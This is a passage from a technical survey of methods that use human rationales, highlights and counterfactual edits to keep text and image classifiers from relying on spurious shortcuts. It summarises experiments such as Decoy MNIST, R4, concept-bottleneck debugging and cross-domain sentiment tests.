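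Kaushik and colleagues scrambled film reviews in both ways, trained classifiers on them, and tested the classifiers on film and Yelp reviews. In some runs the marked words were those that editors had changed, and in others the highlights of Zaidan and colleagues. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with film reviews first and Yelp second. Longformer is a language model for long texts.

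| Model and source of the marks | Marked words scrambled | Unmarked words scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, edits | −11 / −28.7 | −10 / +1.5 |
| BERT, edits | −18.4 / −31.4 | −16.1 / −13.6 |
| SVM, highlights | −11 / −16.9 | −17.3 / −14.6 |
| Longformer, highlights | −14 / −26.4 | −17.3 / +3.9 |

Scrambling the marked words always hurt accuracy more on Yelp than on film reviews, and scrambling the unmarked words always hurt it less. However, scrambling the unmarked words improved Yelp accuracy for only two of the four models. In the first row, with the marked words scrambled, the SVM still got about 77% of film reviews right but only about 51% of Yelp reviews, where guessing would score 50%. The unmarked words evidently contain many cues that work only for films.

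BERT showed a similar pattern in natural language inference. On MNLI, a dataset from other sources, scrambling the marked words lowered its accuracy from 75.6% to 53.3%, and scrambling the unmarked words lowered it to 70.8%. This comparison is weaker because Kaushik and colleagues kept only sentence pairs with at least ten marked words. Many of these pairs had more marked words than unmarked ones, so scrambling the marked words altered more of the text.

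The pattern disappeared when the words were selected using attention weights or gradients instead of by people. People seem to mark the words that stay predictive on new data. But the experiment didn't train a model to use those marks, so it can't show whether such training works.

### Editing only part of the evidence

The argument for edits assumes that editors change all of the evidence. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) works out what happens when they change only some of it.

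In the model, the label y is +1 or −1, and each feature equals y times a fixed mean, plus noise of variance 1. Evidence and shortcuts look the same in the training data, but a shortcut's relation to the label can change in new data. An ideal edit flips the label, moves the evidence to the other class's mean, and leaves the shortcut unchanged.

Take two evidence features with means of 0.5 and 0.87, and a shortcut with a mean of 1. The table gives the least-squares weights under three kinds of training, and the accuracy if the sign of the weighted sum decides the label:

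| Training data | Weights (evidence 1, evidence 2, shortcut) | Shortcut as in training | Shortcut unrelated to label | Shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.17, 0.29, 0.33 | 92% | 76% | 50% |
| Originals and edits of all the evidence | 0.25, 0.43, 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Originals and edits of evidence 1 only | 0.40, 0, 0 | 69% | 69% | 69% |

In the last row, the model stops using both the shortcut and the unedited evidence, just as it would ignore a film's running time if editors never changed it. Here, losing both is worse than not editing at all if the shortcut stops working, but better if the shortcut reverses.

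The outcome depends on how much of the evidence the editors change. Let m be the squared mean of the edited evidence, and suppose the squared means of all the evidence add up to 1. Joshi and He measure a model's error as the average squared difference between its output and the ideal model's output, when the shortcut is unrelated to the label. The error is 1/6 without edits and (1 − m)/(2(1 + m)) with partial edits. In the example, the squared means do add up to 1 and m is 0.25, so partial editing raises the error from 0.17 to 0.30.

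Partial editing therefore does harm when m is below 0.5. Joshi and He put the threshold at 0.767, but their derivation treats the edited and unedited evidence as uncorrelated, although both follow the label and so are correlated. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) analysed the same problem in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*. They measured the angle between each model's weights and the ideal ones, and their formula also gives 0.5 for this case. They expect the problem to be worse in inference than in sentiment classification, because inference has more kinds of evidence and one edit covers less of it. Adding two training constraints to counter the problem improved accuracy on new data by 1.0% to 5.9%.

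### Training on one kind of edit and testing on another

Joshi and He looked for this effect in real edits. In one of their examples, the premise describes a woman beside her two children, who are having pizza. An editor can make the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". A model trained only on the first kind of edit may learn to compare verbs and ignore numbers.

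They sorted the inference edits by type and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on 700 original examples and 700 edits of a single type. The baseline was 1,400 ordinary examples. Each column of the table is a test on one type of edit, with accuracy in per cent:

| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase swaps | Numbers | Negation | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
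| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word swaps | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase swaps | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on word swaps or insertions helped on tests of the same type and mostly hurt on the others, as the theory predicts. But the result for word swaps is fragile. When Joshi and He repeated the experiment with five different samples of the data, training on word swaps beat training on ordinary examples on every type of test. Training on insertions still hurt on four of the five unfamiliar types. The harm largely disappeared with a larger training set of 7,000 examples, only a tenth of which were edits.

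The second task, BoolQ, asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. Replacing 683 of its 9,427 training examples with word swaps improved accuracy on every other type of edit, such as from 61.0% to 70.8% on number edits. Training with negation edits slightly lowered accuracy on word swaps and phrase swaps. Training with real edits can therefore make a model rely less on other evidence, but it doesn't always.

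Joshi and He found that accuracy on MNLI rose as they included more types of edit, with the total fixed at 1,400 examples. Adding more data of the usual kind was less useful. Edits beat ordinary examples only below about 2,000 training examples, which fits Huang and colleagues' finding that edits bring no gain when training sets are the same size. A stronger starting model also reduced the benefit. On MNLI, edits raised BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2%, a difference within the noise, but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%.

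Editors can also strengthen a shortcut that is already in the data. The easiest way to make one sentence contradict another is to add "not", so the edits strengthened an existing link between negation words and contradiction. On MNLI examples that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary examples and 55.7% after training on edits. The edits also strengthened the link between shared words and entailment (the label for a hypothesis that follows from its premise). Models trained on either set scored below 10% on a test for that shortcut, which is too low to tell whether the edits had made them worse.

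### A gradient can be zero at every training point

Gradient penalties have a different weakness. Let s be 1 if a comment names a social group and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose every comment in the training data that names a group is hateful and no other comment is. Consider a model with this logit:

f(s) = 8 max(0, s − 0.25) − 8 max(0, s − 0.75) − 2

A network with two hidden units can compute this. It ignores all the evidence:

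| s | Logit | P(hateful) | Gradient with respect to s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0 |

Every training example has s = 0 or s = 1, and the gradient is zero at both. The model's output rises only between s = 0 and s = 1, where there are no training examples. The penalty of Ross and colleagues is therefore zero, however large λ₁ is, and so are the penalties on the logit and on the probability, so a harmless comment that names a group still gets a hate score of 0.88.

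Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, give a formal version for Gaussian processes, a family of models whose smoothness can be controlled directly. They force the gradient with respect to the shortcut to be zero at every training point, then derive a lower bound on how much the output still changes when the shortcut changes by δ. The bound is proportional to δα/β, where α/β is small only for very smooth functions. The proof uses several approximations, so it is better evidence for the role of smoothness than for the exact size of the change. They also show that in a two-layer network the possible change grows with the size of the weights.

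Strong smoothing would rule out the function above, which has to be flat, then steep, then flat again, but it also restricts how the model uses real evidence. In a small two-dimensional experiment, Heo and colleagues trained a network with a gradient penalty and no smoothing. Its decision boundary did not depend on the shortcut near the training points, but it curved between them. Only a strong penalty on the weights straightened it.

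### Changing the irrelevant part of the input

Heo and colleagues propose altering the irrelevant features by a large amount and training the model to keep its answer. Let m be a mask with 1 on each irrelevant feature. The training loss for an example is

ℓ(f(x), y) + α max ℓ(f(x + ε ⊙ m), y)

where the maximum is over all changes ε of size at most κ in each feature, and α is now just the weight on the second term. If κ is 1, the harmless comments with s = 0 also count at s = 1, where the model above gives the wrong answer.

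This limits the change in output to at most an amount proportional to C, the largest distance along the shortcut from any possible input to the nearest one on which the altered training succeeded. If training succeeds everywhere, C is zero and no smoothing is needed. In practice, the worst change is hard to find. Searching for it with gradients may miss it, and computing guaranteed bounds works poorly for large networks.

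A simpler version adds random noise to the irrelevant features, but it works poorly when there are many of them. Suppose D irrelevant features all equal the label in training, and a single relevant feature equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. After training with random noise of variance 1, the relevant feature gets a weight of K/(D + K). With K = 10, that is 0.91 for one irrelevant feature, 0.50 for ten and 0.01 for a thousand. The noise averages out over many features, so the model can still recover the label from them. This is a concern for long documents, because highlights can leave nearly all of the text unmarked.

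A gradient penalty doesn't have this problem, so the two methods complement each other. In one image task where half of every picture was irrelevant, accuracy on the worst class was 46% with the gradient penalty alone, 51% with searched-for changes alone, and 96% with both.

In text, a person has to decide how to change a shortcut and may overlook some possibilities. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, imagine a classifier that should judge whether a product review is helpful, regardless of whether the reviewer liked the product. An editor sees an enthusiastic review, assumes the reviewer liked the product, and writes a negative version with the same label. But the reviewer may have been sarcastic, and in their example a sarcastic reviewer who likes a product writes in a neutral tone. The classifier learns to treat positive and negative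 reviews alike but may still treat neutral ones differently. Mouli and colleagues recommend giving editors all the likely interpretations instead of letting them pick one.

### How many labels a reason can save

Reasons might also help a model learn from fewer labels. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023) analyse this in *Learning with Explanation Constraints* by treating a reason as a rule that excludes some models before training starts. With fewer models to choose from, a learner is less likely to pick one that fits the training labels by luck.

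The Rademacher complexity Rₙ(H) measures how well the models in a set H can fit random labels on n examples. Let H_τ be the models in H that violate the explanation constraints by at most τ on average. If h has the lowest training error in H_τ, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

err(h) ≤ err(h*_τ) + 2Rₙ(H_τ) + 2√(ln(4/δ)/2n)

where h*_τ is the best model in H_τ. (The full theorem adjusts τ slightly, because people explain only a limited number of examples.) A strict constraint lowers the second term but can raise the first, by excluding every good model.

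For linear models, Pukdee and colleagues assume inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions and weights of length at most B. Without a constraint, Rₙ is at most B/√n. Now require the model's gradient to point within an angle τ of a reference model's gradient. The bound shrinks by the factor

p sin τ + (1 − p)/2, where p = erf(√d sin τ / √2)

With 1,000 features and an angle of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, the factor is 0.10. This term shrinks as 1/√n, so about a hundredth as many labels are enough to keep it the same size. The last term of the inequality doesn't shrink, so the overall saving is smaller.

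But knowing the right weights to within 6 degrees is almost the same as knowing the answer. A highlight provides much less information, because it only identifies the features that should have no weight. If the same three quarters of the features were irrelevant in every example, the standard bound would halve, and a quarter of the labels would be enough to keep this term at its original size.

Neural networks need even tighter constraints. For a two-layer network with m hidden units, the bound improves only if the gradient stays within 2B/(3m) of the reference almost everywhere, where B now limits the total output weight. With B = 10 and m = 100, that limit is 0.067. The constraint must hold far beyond the annotated examples, and Pukdee and colleagues point out that this requires a learnable rule that relates the reasons for different examples. If people's highlights on one comment didn't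 help predict the right highlights on another, a model couldn't generalize from them.

The benefit also fades as labels accumulate, because Rₙ approaches zero with or without the constraint. Any error added by excluding good models remains.

This theory concerns error on data like the training data. For the pneumonia patients, a constraint that forbids the asthma rule would exclude the most accurate model, so it is a bad constraint by this measure, even though a hospital needs it. The theorem therefore can't show that reasons make a model robust.

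### What the annotations and the penalty must achieve

The rationales have to be nearly complete. In Joshi and He's model, editing half of the evidence does only as well as editing none when the shortcut stops working. The film-review highlights of Zaidan and colleagues may cover only about half of the evidence, so they would be too incomplete to use for penalizing unmarked words.

People must also be able to separate the shortcut from the evidence. If editors always change both, for example by turning "Muslims are vermin" into "My neighbours are kind", the edited data in the same model have the same distribution as the originals. The weights then return to 0.17, 0.29 and 0.33, so the editing achieves nothing. Highlights fail in a similar way when annotators mark the group's name as part of the reason.

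Finally, the constraint has to hold wherever the model will be used, and a penalty at the training points doesn't guarantee that. Extract-then-classify models come closer to guaranteeing it, but their extractor still has to meet the same condition.

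## Experiments with planted shortcuts

Researchers can plant a shortcut to test whether rationale supervision keeps a model from using it. They add a false cue that matches the label in the training data, train one model with human rationales and one without, and test both on data where the cue is missing or random. If nothing else differs between the training and test data, any fall in accuracy must come from the cue. Ordinary datasets rarely allow that conclusion, because data from a new hospital or website differ from the training data in many ways at once.

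The drop in accuracy when the cue is randomized shows how much a model depends on it. Suppose a ten-class task has a cue that matches the label in 95% of the training images. A model that used only the cue would score 95% on held-out images with the same pattern and 10% on images with a random cue, while a model that ignored the cue would score the same on both.

However, the experimenters know where they put the cue, so they can mark it perfectly in every example. People annotating real data may not notice a shortcut. These experiments can show whether a method works with good annotations, but not whether real shortcuts are as easy to mark.

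### A grey square that gives away the digit

Ross and colleagues built Decoy MNIST to test their gradient penalty. Each example is a small picture of a handwritten digit with a grey square of 4 × 4 pixels in a randomly chosen corner. In the training pictures, the square's brightness is 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so a 0 has a white square and a 9 a nearly black one. In the test pictures, the brightness is random.

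On plain digits, a small network scored 98% in training and 96% in the test. With the squares added, it scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test. A network that used only the squares would have scored about 10%, so this one must have used the digits too. A score of 55% is what one would expect if it relied on the square in just under half of the test pictures. When Ross and colleagues marked the squares as irrelevant and applied the penalty, test accuracy returned to 96%.

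They got a similar result with tables of numbers. They attached measurements of iris flowers to records of breast tumours so that the species matched the diagnosis. The network's test accuracy was 92% with the flower measurements and 81% without them. After training with the penalty, its accuracy was almost the same with or without them.

On Decoy MNIST, the "find another explanation" procedure, which needs no annotations, also restored accuracy in one round. In later rounds, some models went back to using the squares, so a person would still have had to choose the right model.

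### Fifty annotations in the right place

Another of their experiments used pictures of 5 × 5 coloured pixels in which either of two rules gave the right answer. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Networks trained on labels alone always learned the corner rule. Penalizing networks for relying on the corners made them use the top row instead.

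This took about 1,000 annotated pictures, or 5% of the training data. But 50 were enough if some of them appeared in every batch, the group of examples that the network processes in one training step. Each batch held 256 pictures, so if 50 annotated pictures had been scattered at random among some 20,000, about half of the batches would have contained none, and the penalty would have been zero in those steps. A developer with few annotations can therefore get more out of them by including some in every batch.

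The penalty also changed how many training pictures the network needed. When the penalty covered everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 pictures, compared with almost 10,000 when it trained on labels alone. Penalizing the corners, however, lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn because three pixels can differ in 24 ways, while four corners can match in only four. Real shortcuts are also often easier to learn than the intended rule, so penalizing one may make a model less accurate when labels are scarce.

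### Why not delete the cue?

An annotator who can mark the grey squares in Decoy MNIST can also paint over them. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue that removing a known false cue and training on the clean data is simpler and more effective than penalizing its use. Ross and colleagues did not make this comparison. They preferred a penalty because annotators make mistakes, but that reason doesn't apply to Decoy MNIST, where the marks are perfect.

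Tao and Shokri also think it is much easier to point out the right reason than to list every wrong one in advance. In their experiments with small training sets, the penalty of Ross and colleagues rarely beat training on labels alone. For example, they trained networks on 100 pictures to recognize whether a triangle points up, and tested them on pentagons cut from the middle of such triangles. Average accuracy was 67.3% with labels alone, 60.5% with the penalty and 85.5% with their own method. These pictures had no planted cue, so the result is more about learning from little data than about resisting a shortcut.

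Their method alternates ordinary training on the labels with a second kind of step. This step shows the network only the marked part of the picture, and trains an added layer so that the features of the whole picture resemble those of that part. Keeping the steps separate prevents the two losses from pulling the same parameters in opposite directions. Tao and Shokri suspect this conflict is one reason why adding an explanation loss often fails.

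### Penalizing a whole neighbourhood

The penalty of Ross and colleagues constrains a model only at the training points. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, try to close this gap with a method called R4, short for "robustly right for the right reasons". Its loss for one example is

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖

where m is 1 on each irrelevant feature and 0 elsewhere, and the maximum is over all changes ξ of size less than ε. R4 therefore penalizes the largest gradient anywhere in a neighbourhood of the training point.

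In the earlier model, the hate score is flat near s = 0 and s = 1 but rises steeply between s = 0.25 and s = 0.75. The ordinary penalty on this model is zero. With ε = 0.3, R4 finds a point where the gradient is 8, but with ε = 0.2 it still finds no steep point. If the gradient never exceeds δ in the neighbourhood, changing the irrelevant features by a distance r within it can change the output by at most δr.

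Finding the true maximum is too hard for a large network, so Ghitu and colleagues offer three approximations. The first tries random changes and keeps the worst, and the second uses gradients to search for the worst change. Both can miss the maximum. The third computes guaranteed limits on the gradient, but these are always looser than necessary. Each calculation takes up to four times as long as an ordinary one.

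They tested R4 on Decoy MNIST and on two similar tasks. Decoy DERM adds coloured patches to pictures of skin lesions. Decoy IMDB puts the word "spielberg" before every positive film review in the training data and "jonah" before every negative one, then inserts one of the two at random in each test review. The table shows average accuracy and accuracy on the worst group, in per cent:

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy DERM | Decoy IMDB |
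|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 63.9 / 22.4 | 50.3 / 48.4 | 50.0 / 0.1 |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 92.2 / 85.4 | 68.4 / 68.3 | 71.4 / 64.7 |
| Same penalty plus the guaranteed bounds of Heo and colleagues | 93.1 / 88.1 | 70.2 / 70.1 | – |
| R4, gradient search | 93.5 / 89.5 | 72.3 / 70.5 | 86.8 / 83.0 |
| R4, guaranteed limits | 97.0 / 94.7 | 78.2 / 78.1 | – |

The clearest failure was on the film reviews, where the model trained on labels alone relied so heavily on the planted word that it misclassified almost every review in the worst group. R4 recovered most of the lost performance, but its worst-group score varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 12 points. On Decoy MNIST, some of R4's lead may come from tuning, since Ross and colleagues had restored full accuracy with the original penalty and a different network.

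Ghitu and colleagues also used real skin photographs in which about half of the benign lesions have a coloured patch beside them. Ross and colleagues' penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 51.7% to 63.0% but lowered average accuracy from 82.0% to 72.5%. R4 with random changes raised both, to 78.2% and 87.3% respectively.

### How many masks, and how good?

Ghitu and colleagues report that R4 works with masks on only 20% of the training examples. On Decoy MNIST, the version of R4 with guaranteed limits kept its worst-group accuracy at every nonzero share of masks, while the older methods quickly got worse as masks became scarcer.

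That comparison depends on weight decay, the ordinary penalty on large parameters. Ghitu and colleagues had reduced it in proportion to the number of masks. When they left it at full strength, the accuracy of the other methods hardly depended on the number of masks. They suspect that in much of the earlier work, weight decay contributed more to robustness than the human annotations did, or was at least indispensable. Published gains over an unguided model therefore don't prove that the reasons helped, unless that model had equally well-tuned weight decay. The masks did help R4 with guaranteed limits on Decoy MNIST, since it used no weight decay and failed only when it had no masks. But its accuracy dropped quickly when they changed the number of layers.

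Ghitu and colleagues also deliberately damaged the masks. Shrinking them did little harm. Enlarging them did the most harm, because an enlarged mask also penalizes the use of real evidence. Masks made from incomplete highlights, such as those in the film reviews of Zaidan and colleagues, would do the same. Ghitu and colleagues advise putting effort into the quality of masks rather than their number.

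When data contain several shortcuts, suppressing one can make a model rely more on the others. Experiments with a single planted cue can't reveal this problem.

### Patches, backgrounds and colour casts

In 2026, Dembinsky and colleagues ran a broader test comparing different uses of the same mask. They pasted pictures of ten kinds of clothing onto small photographs and trained models to recognize the kind of clothing. They planted one of three shortcuts in the pictures: a coloured square in the upper left corner, a background whose subject matched the item, or a colour cast over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training pictures. They also made a version with no shortcut.

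They trained two kinds of network: ResNet18, a convolutional network, from scratch, and a vision transformer that had already learned from a large image collection. The mask marked the item of clothing, and a program computed it from the original clothing picture. Each network was trained with each of the four objectives that Ying and colleagues had combined: sufficiency, uncertainty, invariance and alignment. The main results for ResNet18 were:

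| Objective | Accuracy with a random cue | Reliance on the clothing | Match between attributions and mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency (train on the clothing alone) | Clearest gains | Clearest increase | Modest gains |
| Uncertainty (be unsure without the clothing) | Rarely better | Hard to interpret | No consistent gain |
| Invariance and alignment (constrain attributions) | Small, uneven gains | Small, uneven increases | Largest gains |

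Sufficiency raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points, and the attribution constraints raised it by at most 1.6. However, the constraints raised average plausibility, the share of the attribution that falls on the clothing, by up to 14 points. Judging the models by their attributions would therefore have led someone to choose the constraints, even though sufficiency improved accuracy more.

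Even these modest gains are probably overestimates. For each objective, Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength λ that gave the best accuracy with a random cue, which a developer can't do if all their data contain the shortcut.

The benefit depended on the shortcut. No objective helped much when there was no shortcut, or when it matched the label only half the time, since there was little to correct. Sufficiency worked best against squares and strongly correlated backgrounds, which disappear when everything except the clothing is removed. It was weaker and less reliable against colour casts, because the tint remains on the clothing. Attribution constraints were more competitive there, but their gains were also small. Text has similar shortcuts. If the users of one website write in a distinctive style, that style also appears in the words that annotators highlight, so deleting everything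 else won't remove it.

Guidance often lowered accuracy on test pictures in which the shortcut still held, especially when the cue was strong. This is expected, because the cue helps on those pictures. Viviano and colleagues had found a similar trade-off with medical images. Combining all four objectives often caused comparatively large losses on these pictures without keeping the best gains of the separate objectives, although Dembinsky and colleagues did not tune the four strengths together. The transformer showed the same overall pattern, but it had less room to improve because its accuracy without guidance was already higher.

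### Did the models change their evidence?

Dembinsky and colleagues measured reliance directly by testing each model on the clothing without the shortcut and on the shortcut without the clothing. They subtracted the second accuracy from the first to get the model's preference for real evidence. Unguided networks trained with the coloured square were more accurate on the square alone than on the clothing alone, even when the square had matched the label only half the time. Sufficiency most reliably shifted this preference towards the clothing.

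Part of that shift may come from familiarity, because the clothing-only test pictures have the same plain background as the pictures that sufficiency uses in training. The better accuracy on complete pictures with a random cue is stronger evidence because it doesn't have this problem.

The results for faithfulness differed from those for the other measures. Dembinsky and colleagues replaced parts of each picture in order of their attributed importance, first from most to least important and then in reverse. If the attribution is faithful, the prediction should change early when the most important parts are replaced first and late when they are replaced last. Invariance and alignment improved this score in some settings, mostly for gradient-based attributions, but sufficiency often lowered it. When backgrounds matched the label 95% of the time, sufficiency increased accuracy and reliance on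 the clothing but made all six attribution methods less faithful.

With the strongest coloured-square shortcut, training with the combined objective made ResNet18 more accurate and more reliant on the clothing. Its attributions also moved towards the clothing, but they became less faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training shifted the attributions more than it shifted the model's behaviour, so the attributions no longer showed how much the model still relied on the square.

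The attribution constraints guided only one type of attribution, the plain gradient. Plausibility improved much less for methods such as LIME, which alter the image and measure how the output changes, than for other gradient-based methods. One would expect this if the constraints mainly changed the gradients. Guiding a different type of attribution might work better.

### Birds on the wrong background

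Concept bottleneck models have to resist shortcuts in a different way, since nobody marks where the evidence is. Koh and colleagues tested them with TravelingBirds, a set of bird photographs with new backgrounds. They cut out each bird and gave every one of the 200 species its own kind of place, such as a forest path. For the test, they shuffled the places among the species, so a bird that had always appeared on a forest path might now appear in a coffee shop. The table compares the error rates with those on the original photographs:

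| Model | Original photographs | TravelingBirds test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The ordinary network was the most accurate on the original photographs and the least accurate after the backgrounds changed. Even so, the bottleneck models were wrong almost half the time on the changed backgrounds. The first column is only a rough baseline, because cutting out and pasting a bird also changes the picture.

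Koh and colleagues attribute the advantage to concepts being shared between species. Every concept they used occurs in at least ten species, so birds with black wings appeared in at least ten kinds of place during training, and no single place was a good sign of black wings. Because every bird of a species has the same concept labels, a network could still memorize all the places where black-winged species appear, but learning to recognize black wings is probably easier.

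However, the share of wrong concept predictions roughly doubled, from about 3% on the original photographs to about 7%. With 112 concepts, that is about eight mistakes per bird.

A harm classifier would probably get less protection from this effect because it has only two labels. If nearly all hateful comments in the training data demean a group and almost no harmless ones do, any shortcut for "hateful" works equally well for "demeans a group". To prevent this, the developers would need harmless comments that contain demeaning statements, such as comments that quote one to object to it, and hateful comments that don't.

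### Removing a concept and retraining

Some newer models find their own concepts instead of learning them from human labels. If such a model uses the background, "beach" or "forest" may appear in its list of concepts, and a person can remove it. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, found that removal alone is not enough, because the remaining concepts can carry the same information. A model that depended heavily on the removed concepts may also have little else to base its predictions on.

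Retraining on the same data can bring the shortcut back. In one model that separated waterbirds from land birds, users removed concepts such as "beach", "lake" and "forest". After ordinary retraining, "water" and "bamboo" were among the model's most important concepts.

Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, therefore changes the data before retraining. It uses the model's own scores for the rejected concepts to identify which training images contain them, then weights each image so that those concepts are independent of the label. Suppose 45 of 50 waterbirds are on water and 45 of 50 land birds are on land. If background and label were unrelated, each of the four combinations would have 25 images. A waterbird on water therefore gets a weight of 25/45, or 0.56, and a waterbird on land gets 25/5, or 5.

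Large weights on a few images make training unstable, and weights can't help if a combination never occurs. CBDebug therefore also mixes pictures of the rejected concepts into other training images, for example by adding bamboo to a waterbird on water.

Six people tried the method on two kinds of model. PIP-Net uses recurring image patches as concepts, and Post-hoc CBM uses phrases that CLIP matches to images. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water:

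| Treatment | PIP-Net | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 25.8 |
| Remove concepts | 74.4 | 13.9 |
| Remove, then retrain as usual | 72.5 | 33.2 |
| Remove, reweight and retrain | 74.2 | 55.6 |
| Full CBDebug | 79.4 | 51.9 |

For Post-hoc CBM, removing concepts without retraining worsened the results. Ordinary retraining helped a little, but most of the improvement came from reweighting. Results for this model varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 16 points for full CBDebug. On MetaShift, another set of photographs with known shortcuts, full CBDebug gained about 5 points with either model.

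This kind of feedback takes little effort. A user reviews about 10 to 30 concepts for Post-hoc CBM, or 100 to 200 for PIP-Net, and does not have to annotate individual training images. A language model can also review the concepts instead of a user. With its choices, worst-group accuracy for Post-hoc CBM rose to 58.3% on Waterbirds. On photographs of celebrities, it rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

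The method treats a rejected concept as irrelevant to every class, which is too crude for a harm classifier. A user who rejected the names of religious groups to prevent false alarms would also remove real evidence of harm. Users also can't reject a shortcut that isn't on the list.

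## Tests on independently collected data

The people who highlighted film reviews for Zaidan and colleagues did not know which shortcuts the reviews contained, or that researchers would later use restaurant reviews to test classifiers trained on the film reviews. Most developers similarly don't know how their training data differ from the data their classifier will be used on. Training on one real dataset and testing on another is therefore more relevant to them than planting a shortcut that the experimenters can mark perfectly.

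The results are harder to interpret because the new texts differ from the training texts in several ways at once. Restaurant reviews, for example, differ from film reviews in subject, length and vocabulary, so a fall in accuracy may mean that a shortcut has stopped working or just that the reviews contain words that were not in the training data. Accuracy can also rise because the new texts are easier to classify. In one experiment below, a model trained on film reviews classified 93.1% of film reviews and 94.7% of Yelp reviews correctly.

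The meaning of the labels can change too. If two sets of guidelines lead to different labels for one post in ten, a classifier that has learned the first set perfectly will score only 90% on data labelled under the second. Katakkar and colleagues left hate speech out of their experiments for this reason.

### From film reviews to product reviews

Katakkar and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,200 of the highlighted film reviews and tested them on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. They used both classify-and-extract, whose classifier reads the whole text, and extract-then-classify, whose classifier reads only the extracted words. The table shows the average percentage accuracy over five runs. ELECTRA is another small language model.

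| Model and test data | Labels only | Classify-and-extract | Extract-then-classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 85.9 | 89.9 | 90.4 |
| BERT, Amazon | 78.1 | 83.5 | 92.3 |
| BERT, Yelp | 86.8 | 85.7 | 91.6 |
| BERT, tweets | 70.6 | 73.2 | 68.6 |
| ELECTRA, film reviews | 93.2 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
| ELECTRA, Amazon | 72.8 | 75.5 | 84.2 |
| ELECTRA, Yelp | 79.0 | 84.6 | 94.7 |
| ELECTRA, tweets | 67.5 | 72.5 | 66.7 |

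The gains on Amazon and Yelp were large, especially for extract-then-classify. ELECTRA's accuracy on film reviews hardly changed, so someone who tested only on them would have concluded that the highlights did not help.

It is less clear that the human highlights caused the gains. Extract-then-classify also shortens the text, and Jain and colleagues originally designed it to work without human highlights. Katakkar and colleagues compared the method only with a classifier trained on labels, so some of the gains may come from the extraction itself.

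With highlights on a quarter of the reviews, classify-and-extract raised accuracy on Amazon from 78.1% to 85.3% for BERT and from 72.8% to 79.0% for ELECTRA. On Yelp, ELECTRA improved from 79.0% to 84.5%, but BERT barely changed (86.8% to 86.9%), although the paper's introduction reports gains of about six points for both models on both sites. Highlighting the remaining reviews didn't help further, and BERT's accuracy on Amazon fell to 83.5%. Katakkar and colleagues suspect that the balance between the two losses happened to suit the smaller share of highlights, and that more tuning would have fixed this.

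Katakkar and colleagues also retested the SVM of Zaidan and colleagues. With 300 highlighted reviews, the SVM scored 65.9% on Amazon and 72.0% on Yelp. With 1,200 reviews and labels only, it scored 50.9% and 55.7%. Highlighting roughly doubles the annotation time, so 300 highlighted reviews take about as long to annotate as 600 with labels only, yet they gave better results than 1,200. However, the plain SVM was a weak baseline. It scored only 75.2% on film reviews, while Zaidan and colleagues had reached 88.5% with 1,600 of them, and Katakkar and colleagues fixed its settings in advance instead of tuning them.

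### Why highlights did not help with inference

In natural language inference, the same two designs brought no gain on other data. Katakkar and colleagues trained models on 6,318 highlighted sentence pairs from e-SNLI and tested them on MNLI. On the first of MNLI's two test sets, BERT's F1 was 69.7 with labels only, 68.1 with classify-and-extract and 69.8 with extract-then-classify. ELECTRA's F1 fell from 86.5 with labels only to 81.9 with classify-and-extract and 77.1 with extract-then-classify. With labels only, ELECTRA reached 85.4 after training on just 3,000 pairs.

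Their explanation is that learning which words people mark helps a sentiment classifier more than an inference model, which has to compare two sentences. Annotators marked about 21% of the vocabulary at least once in the film reviews and about 80% in the inference data. A word like "amazing" usually signals a good review, but no word signals entailment by itself. "Sleeping" supports entailment if the premise describes someone asleep and contradiction if it describes someone running.

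This is plausible, but it rests on only two tasks, and the two percentages partly reflect the length of the texts. Film reviews are long and contain many plot details that nobody would highlight, while the inference sentences are short. The explanation also fits the Amazon results poorly. BERT improved most on Amazon, even though only 46% of the words marked in film reviews occur in the Amazon reviews, and fewer than half of those are associated with the same label there.

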